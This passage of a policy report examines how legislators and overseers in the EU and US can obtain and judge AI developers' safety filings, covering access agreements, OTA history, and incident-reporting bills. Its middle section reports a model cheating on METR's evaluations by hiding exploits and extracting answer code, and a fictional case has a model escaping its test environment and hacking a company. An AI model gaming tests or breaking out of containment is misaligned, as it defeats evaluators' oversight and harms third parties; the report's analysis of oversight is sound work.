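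An agreement between the European Parliament and the Commission, which the two revised this year, gives a short list of people and bodies the right to request confidential information: Parliament's president, the chairs of the committees concerned, Parliament's two leadership bodies and the heads of certain delegations. Parliament's *Report on the revision of the Framework Agreement* (2026) reproduces the text. The agreement covers classified documents and "sensitive non-classified" ones, which include professional secrets and therefore most of what developers file.

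Under its agreement with Parliament, the Commission must forward whatever Parliament needs to do its work, but both sides must respect "business secrecy". The agreement does not settle which duty takes priority. The two institutions' presidents try to resolve disputes. If they cannot agree, Parliament's president sets a deadline, the Commission gives its final position in writing, and Parliament can go to court.

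The agreement excludes unfinished "infringement procedures" and competition cases. In EU usage, an infringement procedure is a case against a member state, so the exclusion probably does not cover an investigation of an AI developer. The Commission could still argue that the same reasons for secrecy apply to one.

(Leaks can help members. If an internal Commission document that Parliament has not received circulates outside the institutions, Parliament's president may ask for it and share it with any member who wants it.)

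The European Parliament approved the revised agreement by 446 votes to 100, with 72 abstentions. The two presidents then signed it, as CDE Almería's *The Commission and the European Parliament have signed an agreement* (2026) reported on 29 April. In a draft letter, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, objected to several provisions, including those on passing classified information to Parliament, and reserved the right to sue. It is unclear whether the Council sent the letter, and no lawsuit appears to have followed.

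Parliament's strongest tool is a committee of inquiry, which can investigate maladministration in applying EU law. A quarter of members can request one, but the full Parliament has to vote to create it. The Commission must supply documents to the committee unless secrecy rules forbid it. An inquiry committee cannot punish an official who refuses to cooperate, so it is weaker than a US congressional committee with subpoena power.

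### Requests from the public

Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident can ask the Commission for a document. Officials have 15 working days to answer and can extend that once by another 15. They can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless a stronger public interest favours release. They must refuse if disclosure would harm public security.

EU courts let the Commission presume that disclosing some kinds of file, such as those in merger cases, would cause harm, so officials can reject a request without examining each document. No court appears to have decided whether this presumption applies to AI safety reports, but the Commission has already used a similar argument to withhold the social media company X's assessment of its own risks under the Digital Services Act. It said that publication could undermine its investigation of the company.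 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, found this to be maladministration, according to MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026). In her view, the Commission should have assessed the report itself instead of relying on general arguments.

Anyone who wants an AI safety report can cite that finding, but the precedent is imperfect. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to eventually publish a version of their risk reports, while the AI Act has no such requirement for developers' safety reports. An AI safety report may also describe dangerous abilities in more detail than a platform's risk report does.

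The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions. She can inspect the Commission's files, including confidential ones, but she cannot publish the confidential information in them or overrule the Commission. She told The Brussels Times that 70% of her inquiries into how the Commission handles document requests concern delays (*European Ombudsman at a crossroads*). In March Parliament voted 602 to 9 for an "ambitious" revision of the access rules, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for "ambitious" revision of rules on access to documents* (2026), but the vote does not change the law.

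Members of Parliament also use the Ombudsman. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* records that she opened an inquiry on 19 February after a member complained about the Code of Practice. The AI Act requires developers to keep information about the energy they use to develop models, and the member thought the Code allowed exceptions. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that she asked the Commission for a clearer explanation. The case concerns the rules rather than how the Office handles a filing.

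### A member asks to read a safety report

Suppose a member of the internal market committee wants to read a company's report on its newest model. She begins with a written question. Several weeks later the Commission replies that the company has submitted a report and that Article 78 prevents it from giving details. She then finds the company's public summary. Under the Code, signatories should publish summaries when that would help manage systemic risk, but they may remove sensitive passages, and she cannot tell what is missing.

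Next she files a public request. The Commission refuses, citing the company's commercial interests, and refuses again after an internal review. She could complain to the Ombudsman or sue in the General Court, the EU's lower court. A lawsuit would probably take more than a year. Even if she won, the court would only annul the refusal, and the Commission would have to decide again.

Her best chance is to persuade her committee's chair to use the agreement with the Commission. The chair would write to Virkkunen and specify which categories of people would read the report. The agreement requires the Commission to get permission before forwarding a document that came from a member state or a foreign government, but not one that came from a company, so the developer can object but has no veto under the agreement.

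The Commission will probably offer a private briefing first and perhaps a redacted copy of the report later. If it sends the report as sensitive but unclassified, Parliament receives an encrypted file and records everyone who opens it. If officials have classified the report as confidential because it describes a working cyberattack, a member of Parliament must read it in a secure room without a phone or photocopier. The member would normally need a security clearance, though Parliament's president can accept a signed promise of secrecy from some members whose countries do not provide clearances.

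She could expect a briefing within weeks. She is unlikely to see the full report unless the chair is willing to take the dispute to the presidents, and she couldn't publish any of it without the Commission's consent. The report would contain only what the company told the Office. To learn whether the Office acted on it, she should ask for the Office's assessment and its letters to the company.

### Auditors, scientists and governments

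The European Court of Auditors has a broader right to documents than Parliament does. EU institutions must give it any document or information it needs for an audit. It mainly audits finances, but it also examines whether programmes achieve their aims, so it could check whether the Office reads incident reports promptly and stores them safely. Disputes over access could still arise. In reports published in 2016 and 2018, the auditors complained that the European Central Bank had withheld documents about its supervision of banks, and the two agreed on access only in 2019. The Commission has a broader duty to the auditors than the bank had, so it would find it harder to refuse.

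The scientific panel knows more about AI but has less power over the Office. It has 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate of Oxford University is the Office's lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model if a simple majority agrees, according to the rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. An alert would help a later overseer by showing when the Office learned of the danger. But the Commission selects the panel's members and can hire them to test models, so some would be judging their own or their colleagues' work.

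National governments are represented on the AI Board, which advises on applying the Act, as the law firm CMS explains. Board members can question the AI Office's officials at meetings, but the Act gives them no general right to read developers' filings. The Office is also the Board's secretariat, so it helps prepare the meetings at which governments might question it.

### In court

A developer can ask the General Court to cancel or reduce a fine, though the judges can also increase it. The developer can also challenge a binding demand for information. In 2016 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled a demand sent to a German cement company because the Commission had not explained clearly enough what it suspected.

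Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can then normally read the Commission's file without redactions, but they may not share the confidential parts with the company. They do not see internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel, so they would not find an evaluator's original draft if a manager had toned it down. They could ask the General Court to order the Commission to produce that draft.

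The General Court's judges can read confidential material and decide whether the other side should get all of it, a redacted version or a summary. When disclosure would harm the security of the EU or a member state, they may rely on evidence that one side has not seen, but only as far as strictly necessary. The court has no equivalent of Britain's special advocates, so nobody challenges that evidence on behalf of the side that has not seen it.

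In urgent cases, the Commission can also block a model before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. The company could ask the court's president to suspend the order. EU judges rarely grant a suspension because of lost revenue alone, so the company might have to wait for the court to decide the full case.

As in the United States, courts offer little help to people who think the Office has not done enough, because a member of the public can usually challenge a Commission decision only if it affects her directly and individually.

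### Since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

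The two accounts also leave some doubt about whether companies had to answer. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq calls them legally binding, but also says that companies need not answer "simple" requests about some AI systems the Office supervises. Requests to model developers fall under a different provision, Article 91, and the Act allows fines for ignoring them, so the recipients would have been unwise to assume from the title that they didn't have to reply.

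Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one asking developers of advanced models about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other asking more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing safety and security replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, so Arab48 may have combined the two sets. The Commission has not published the recipients' names, so journalists do not know which companies to ask about their replies, and members of Parliament cannot easily tell whether the Office left out an important developer. No fine appears to have followed by early December.

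The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that total included people who fund research and promote AI. The number who read safety reports would be more useful, and a member of the European Parliament could ask for it in a written question without revealing any company's secrets.

The Office also receives reports through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* from people with a professional connection to the companies it supervises. They can stay anonymous, unlike people who use the Office's two complaint channels, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The Office should tell whistleblowers within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says that people who report breaches of the AI Act gained full protection against retaliation under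 EU whistleblower law only on 2 August 2026. That protection may not much help an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer dismisses her.

These reports go to the AI Office, so the tool is of little use to an official who sees a colleague ignore a safety report. She could go to OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, which also investigates serious misconduct by EU staff. OLAF belongs to the Commission, but its head may not take instructions from the Commission about investigations. If OLAF or her own managers do not act within a reasonable time, EU staff rules protect her in going to the Ombudsman or to the president of Parliament or of the Court of Auditors.

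## Do overseers have the expertise to judge what they are shown?

An overseer who obtains a test report still has to understand it. Suppose a committee gets CAISSI's file on a new model and finds a single number for how much software work the model can do by itself. The committee could confirm that the agency copied the number correctly and still badly misjudge the model. A public test from June 2026 shows how easily this could happen.

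### One model, three scores

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, uses a measure called the 50% time horizon. Testers give a model software tasks and estimate how long each one would take a skilled person. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, and the horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to half. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon measures human working time, not how long the model can keep running.

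METR (2026) tried the measure on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task the model hid exploits in its draft submissions to learn about the tests it would face. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The score depended on what the testers did with such attempts:

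| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the test's reliable range |

An invented example shows why the gap is so wide. Suppose ten tasks would each take a person 40 hours, and a model solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate is 2 of 10, or 20%. If the testers discard the tasks where it cheated, the rate is 2 of 5, or 40%, but that leaves half as much data. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 of 10, or 70%, and only then would the model's horizon be longer than 40 hours.

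METR considered none of its three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise puts the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a score of 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, so an overseer who saw only that figure would have thought the model unremarkable. She would not know that a different scoring rule raised the result to 270 hours, or that the model had repeatedly tried to get around its tests, which may matter more for safety than the score. If she saw only the 270-hour figure, she might demand an emergency hearing on very weak evidence.

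She could learn most of this by asking questions that require no technical training. How many attempts did the testers discard or mark down, and what would the score be if they hadn't? How wide is the margin of error? What other evidence supports the conclusion, and who supplied it?

An overseer should also ask who could change or block an evaluator's report. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed none of its conclusions in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

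Overseers would find it hard to reach some of METR's reasoning by asking standard questions. METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A legislator who read a report showing little misbehaviour by that model would naturally worry less, unless someone who understood how developers train models warned her.

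### The office Congress closed

Congress once employed people to give that kind of warning, at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett had complained that committees got their expert advice from the same scientists who had devised a programme and would spend its money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

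The board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party. Committee chairs could request studies, including on behalf of their senior minority member. The staff hired contractors and set up advisory panels that brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed with each other. OTA's reports set out options and left the choice to Congress. The office produced about 750 publications, and its annual budget grew from $2 million to $21.3 million in 1995, or $33.4 million in 2019 prices. The law capped its employees at 143 for most of its last decade, though counts that apparently include contractors reached 210.

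OTA took years to win both parties' trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) recounts that by 1977 its first director had resigned, a columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over, and board members had their own aides working inside it. The board then stopped taking part in hiring and choosing panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper that cast doubt on President Reagan's missile defence plan, and OTA refused. The Heritage Foundation accused the office of political bias and of disclosing highly sensitive information. Three outside reviewers backed the paper, but OTA's director had picked them, and Heritage thought they were also unsympathetic to missile defence. An adviser who tells Congress that a secret AI test is worthless would probably face similar pressure and accusations.

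In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding OTA as part of its promise to shrink government. OTA cost $22 million, less than 1% of the $2.4 billion legislative budget (AIP, 1995). Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, admitted that OTA had done a good job but said GAO, the Congressional Research Service and others could do the same work.

Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*, attributes the office's closure more to conservatives' hostility, especially after the missile defence dispute. The Federation of American Scientists says too few members ever used the office. Both explanations are plausible. The office mainly served committee chairs, so few other members defended it, and its studies could take 18 months or more, so they often arrived after the vote.

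Congress never repealed the law that created OTA. That law requires executive agencies to give the office information it requests and lets its board issue subpoenas by majority vote. A revived OTA would have its own claim to CAISI's files, though the Commerce Department could still cite the secrecy statutes to withhold them. The law also forbids OTA to operate laboratories or test facilities, so its staff could check the government's tests of a model but might not be allowed to repeat them.

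Attempts to revive OTA have failed for years. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final law provided nothing and added $40 million to GAO's budget, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die*. Four House Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced another bill on 29 October 2026. It would let any member ask for technical help without the board's approval and get an answer within 14 days, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. This would address the complaints about speed and narrow access. But the bill specifies no funding, and the most recent request was for $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. That is less than a third of OTA's last full budget, before adjusting for 30 years of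 inflation.

### Who advises legislators now

GAO says Congress already has a replacement for OTA in GAO's science and technology team, which started in 2019 with 49 analysts and a plan to reach 140. The team gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request*, and GAO's chief scientist told Duffany that the team can meet "almost any congressional S&T need". Critics often cite Senator Grassley's 1995 comparison, in which 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates and 4% of GAO's did, but that comparison predates the team by 24 years.

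GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists more than 40 completed or ongoing technology assessments since 2019. Several concern AI, including its use in cybersecurity and how developers build generative models, but no title refers to government testing of frontier models. GAO's total staff is shrinking, from the equivalent of 3,556 full-time employees in fiscal year 2025 to a planned 3,210 in 2027. House Republicans had proposed cutting its budget by about half in 2025, but Congress kept the appropriation flat, so inflation is reducing its value.

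The science team also has no law establishing it and relies on instructions that accompany spending bills. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, would make the team permanent.

The Congressional Research Service had 543 employees in the 2019 budget year, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Office of Technology Assessment*, but they cover every subject on which Congress legislates. Members' own offices have even fewer staff, and Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that in October 2026 no House member appeared to directly employ an aide to work only on AI. Moran, a Republican, plans to have one in the next Congress. Fellowships such as TechCongress place technologists in other offices.

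Senate staff have also had little chance to use the AI systems that worry senators. Security rules allowed them three chatbots but none of the "agents" that carry out tasks on a computer, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). The caution is reasonable, because an agent with access to Senate files could leak them. But the Senate could let staff try agents on an isolated computer that holds nothing confidential.

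A technologist also needs a security clearance to read the NSA's classified results, which can take months to get. A fellow with a one-year term might spend much of it waiting. Committees would do better to hire someone who already has a clearance, or to start the clearance process before the fellowship begins.

The evidence on how much legislators understand is mostly anecdotal. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a discussion that a House Oversight subcommittee held with AI executives and academics in April 2026. Members asked about fake pornography, military uses and how to attract AI firms to their districts. One asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", and the founder of a technology think tank replied that he didn't think AI would kill us. These are fair questions for politicians to ask, but they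 invite opinions, whereas asking how testers scored a particular result gets an answer that somebody can check.

State legislatures face the same problem with fewer advisers. California is better off than most because a nonprofit science council places scientists and engineers with doctorates in its Legislature for a year at a time.

Other parliaments kept the kind of office that Congress closed. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, writes short briefings for both houses and asks outside experts to review them. The European Parliament has a panel of members, STOA, that commissions studies, mainly from outside researchers. Either body can explain to a member what a time horizon is, but the member would have to obtain the report first, because neither body has the legal power to demand confidential filings.

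### Experts or auditors?

Supporters of in-house experts argue that Congress will otherwise depend on people with something to sell. AI companies' lobbyists are already offering legislators draft bills, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). The opposing argument is that overseers don't have to judge the science. They can check whether officials followed the rules and told the truth, much as auditors found unsupported statements in the FBI's surveillance applications without being spy-catchers themselves. How far that gets an overseer depends on what she wants to know about the agency:

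| Question about the agency | What a procedural check can establish | What takes technical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does it read the filings and act on them? | Who opened a filing, when, and what they did next | Whether the response suited the danger |
| Does it protect them? | Whether only approved people have access | Which files would help an attacker most |
| Does it use them lawfully? | Who received them and under what authority | Usually little |
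| Does it describe them truthfully? | Whether its summary matches the original | Whether an accurate summary is misleading |

The case for having overseers check procedure is strong when they are judging whether an agency protected information and used it lawfully, because most of the evidence is in logs, contracts and emails. It is weakest when they are judging whether the agency described the information truthfully. An auditor who found "11.3 hours" in both METR's results and an agency's summary would report that they matched, even if the summary misstated what the figure meant.

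Overseers could fix that problem by requiring agencies to give the margin of error and the result under other reasonable scoring rules. But someone has to know enough to write the requirement and revise it when models spoil tests in new ways. Even the 11.3-hour figure excludes only the cheating that METR detected. A few permanent specialists could keep the list of questions current and tell auditors which answers look odd. That is a much smaller job than OTA's, and the science team at GAO could do it if Congress paid for the staff.

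Borrowing experts is cheaper, and the surveillance court already does it with its panel of outside advocates. It works best when a committee knows what it wants examined, since a visiting scientist can't investigate a problem that nobody has noticed. Borrowed experts may also have divided loyalties, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

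The October bill would let OTA's successor bring in specialists from industry and universities for up to a year, with measures to prevent or reduce conflicts of interest. On most subjects, a specialist can avoid her employer's business, but that is nearly impossible here because so few companies build frontier models. An engineer on leave from Anthropic who read a filing would learn about either her own employer or a direct competitor, and she would expect to return to her job within the year. She could still teach staff how testing works or help write questions without seeing any filings.

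The Office of Technology Assessment dealt with bias partly by seating opponents on the same panel, but a committee can't invite OpenAI's rivals to discuss its trade secrets. For confidential filings, the committee would have to rely more on academics and former employees, and ask them about shares, research funding and job offers that might bias them. These experts' contracts should let a developer identify trade secrets before publication, but not block a conclusion, as OpenAI had the power to do with METR. The committee should receive the full findings, including anything left out of the published version.

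## What access rights and reporting duties would AI overseers need?

Even an overseer with good advisers needs to receive the reports. Several bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would require AI developers to report dangerous incidents to a federal agency, but they devote much less text to what the agency must then tell Congress. Some of that text would let officials legally withhold a serious report from Congress.

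### Ten people and a telephone call

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor of the bill, H.R. 9477, and shows that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models and developers to cover. A covered developer would then have to report any event on the bill's list within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had occurred.

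The list is much wider than California's. It includes a model trying to evade human oversight, deceive its testers or get into systems without permission. It also includes stolen weights, and model abilities in hacking, weapons or AI research that could pose serious risks. A near miss counts if only luck prevented the harm. Each report must describe what happened, when the developer discovered it, the known causes and any implications for national security.

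Commerce has to pass on some of this information. If a report presents "an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm", the Commerce Secretary has 48 hours to inform the four party leaders and the chairs of six committees. The Secretary has 30 days to inform them of supplemental reports, which developers send as they learn more.

Read literally, those deadlines don't cover an initial report about a danger that has passed. The ten would hear about it only if the developer later sent a supplement. The drafters may not have intended this gap, since the 30-day rule covers reports under "paragraph (2)", and another paragraph (2) in the bill lists all the reportable events. Moran promised 48-hour notice of evidence that a model can improve itself, in an announcement the Gladewater Mirror printed as *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill would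 require that notice only if the risk was imminent or ongoing, and Commerce would in practice make that judgement.

The Secretary must "inform" the ten people of each report. That word does not clearly require giving them a copy, and a short telephone call might be enough.

The choice of recipients also favours whichever party controls Congress. From January 2027, eight of the ten would be Democrats, whereas the Gang of Eight is evenly split. Adding the six committees' ranking members would make 16 people, eight from each party. It would also help with the objection that members will use incident reports for partisan attacks, because a ranking member who had read the full report could respond if a chair quoted only one alarming sentence. A chair who wanted to protect the president could not quietly ignore a notice that the ranking member had also received. The bill does not mention cleared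 staff. Without them, a recipient could be unable to assess a notice, just as Senator Rockefeller said in 2003 that he could not fully evaluate the NSA's surveillance activities without consulting staff.

### The other plans

The main alternative in the U.S. House of Representatives is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident, including loss of control of a model, require no harm.

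| | Moran bill | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who in Congress hears of incidents | Ten party leaders and committee chairs | Congress as a whole |
| How soon | 48 hours for imminent or ongoing danger; 30 days for supplements | Once a year, starting by January 2028 |
| In what detail | Notice of each report | Anonymised, combined information |
| Is the minority included? | Its two leaders, but no ranking members | Yes |
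| Are cleared staff included? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who audits the agency? | Nobody specified | Nobody specified; GAO reviews the market for private verifiers |
| What if the agency stays silent? | No stated consequence | No stated consequence |

The FRONTIER Act gives developers less time than the Moran bill but makes Congress wait far longer. Its annual report would have much the same weaknesses as California's. The act does better on emergency orders, which restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive each order, plus a report every six months on how Commerce had used the power, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

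State attorneys general could also sign up to receive the incident reports. Officials whom the president does not control would then have copies, so Commerce would be taking a risk if it misdescribed a report to Congress.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, also on LessWrong, notes that a single line in the Act's definitions creates the under secretary's post. The line lets the Commerce Secretary fill the post. Presidents normally nominate under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, so senators would lose a chance to demand promises about access before the official took office.

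On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act, one of two House plans that followed that month. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new reporting duties on developers, while the revision would keep state laws that protect the public more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). No bill text had appeared by 26 November. The change would matter to overseers because they could compare state filings with the federal agency's account.

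The other November plan is the American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on the 10th. It would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The deadline gives officials a strong reason to finish on time, but it does not help a committee learn what they found.

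Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). It would create an AI Safety Board. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz's objection was enough to stop it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). If a new board received developers' filings, it would become a holding agency too, and someone would have to oversee it. A bill from the next Congress would face similar obstacles, because 56 Democratic senators are four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate.

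### One break-in, two sets of rules

Suppose a fictional developer, Tarn, is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. Over a weekend, the model escapes its test environment, breaks into a logistics company's systems and copies some files. Tarn's engineers discover this at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028 and stop the model, but they cannot tell whether it left itself a way back in.

The table assumes that today's federal rules are still in force in the second column. In the third, the Moran bill is law, and Commerce has decided that urgent reports are due within 24 hours. (The bill requires "expedited" reports but leaves the number of hours to the department.)

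| Time | Present federal rules | Moran bill | Where officials could delay or soften the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 March, 9 a.m. (hour 0) | No AI law sets a deadline for telling an agency | Tarn's reporting deadlines start to run | Commerce could have written a looser deadline for urgent reports |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. (hour 24) | Tarn telephones CISA by choice | Tarn files an urgent report with Commerce | Commerce could decide that the danger ended when Tarn stopped the agent |
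| Thursday, 9 a.m. (hour 72) | No AI law requires officials to tell Congress | Commerce must have informed the ten leaders | The notice could mention "unauthorised access during testing" and omit the stolen files |
| Monday 27 March (day 21) | Tarn finds that the files named 40,000 customers and decides whether to tell anyone in government | Tarn sends a supplement | Officials could hold the supplement for the full 30 days |
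| Wednesday 26 April (day 51) | A chair who has read about the attack writes to Commerce | Commerce must have told the ten about the supplement | The second notice could be as vague as the first |

The second column may be slightly too bleak. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process, and three agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents during training. A developer would be unwise to ignore such a demand. But it came from the executive branch and created no duty to tell Congress. (If the logistics company is publicly traded and considers the attack material, it must tell its investors within four business days.)

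The Moran bill has a narrow exemption for behaviour in tests, which Tarn's lawyers might try to invoke. It applies only if an evaluation designed to produce the behaviour was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would do something similar in production. Tarn designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sealed environment, not an attack on a logistics company. The exemption also does not cover the bill's separate category for dangerous hacking abilities.

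Tarn might have a better argument under the AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with Democrat Ted Lieu two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would give developers 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, but only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill also covers only systems that a developer offers to others, and Tarn had not released its model.

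Under the July FRONTIER Act, Tarn would probably have to report a loss of control by Thursday. Congress might first read about it, without Tarn's name, in the report due by 1 January 2029.

Two additions to the Moran bill would close most of the gaps in the table. The first would require Commerce to forward the developer's own description unaltered, as agency heads must with an inspector general's seven-day letter. The second would require officials who decide that a danger is not imminent or ongoing to send their written reasons to the same recipients, so that they could no longer hide the decision, though they could still be wrong about the danger.

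### Will companies say less?

Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies, MeriTalk reported. Companies may be less candid if they expect a congressional committee to read what they write. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem for fifty years.

In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks before, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports instead.

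NASA's aviation safety reporting programme has received more than two million reports. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

That is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if the recipient cannot punish them for it. It does not show how much pilots leave out, or whether NASA's independence matters more than the waiver. AI companies are also much easier than pilots to identify from an anonymous report, so a law would have to rely more on limiting how the government uses the reports.

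The Moran bill gives developers who report incidents broad protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, and no government could use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action. Officials could still act on the information to prevent harm, penalise a developer for failing to report, or sue over the incident using evidence they obtained independently. Unlike the FAA, the bill makes no exception for crimes. Congress should at least make clear that committees may use the reports when they write laws, because a developer could argue that this counts as the federal government using them "to regulate".

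Experience with cybersecurity suggests that regular audits of how an agency protects AI filings could make developers more candid. A 2015 law protected companies from some lawsuits if they shared information about threats with the government. Despite this protection, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the volume shared through the department's automated system had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns.

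The worry about candour is most serious for information that companies can stop providing, and several proposals rely on voluntary reports. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national hub for AI incidents, and House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme for flaws. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make government testing compulsory but leave incident reporting voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

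Denying Congress a right of access would not give companies the secrecy they want, because courts since the 1970s have let committees obtain trade secrets from agencies willing to share them. A developer's secrets might be safer under a law with fixed rules about copying and storage than under a hurried subpoena after a scandal.

Congress could also have incidents investigated by a body that cannot punish anyone. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a Republican bill with a Democratic co-sponsor, would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could not regulate anyone, and its findings would not make anyone liable. If a majority of its members voted to open an investigation, the board would give Congress an account that the Commerce Department had not written.

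### A duty to inform and a right to ask

In August, five senators wrote to the administration that it was "essential" for the executive to keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses powers Congress has delegated, according to the letter published by Senator Warner's office. They were making a request. A legal right to the documents would have strengthened their position, but they would still have had to know what to request.

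A duty to inform gives overseers information they would not have known to request. Its weakness, as the intelligence committees have often found, is that the agency decides what qualifies. Congress therefore needs both a duty to inform and a right of access, and a way to use them together. Commerce could number each filing and send the committees a monthly list showing each filing's number, date and general type of incident. If a committee had received notices about filings 1 to 13 and 15, it could ask for number 14. The list would reveal almost nothing useful to a hacker or a rival.

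Congress needs complete filings to check whether Commerce described them honestly, but not to establish whether Commerce read them promptly. The developer's plain description could go to the committees, and the working details of an attack could stay in a secure reading room until engineers had fixed the flaw.

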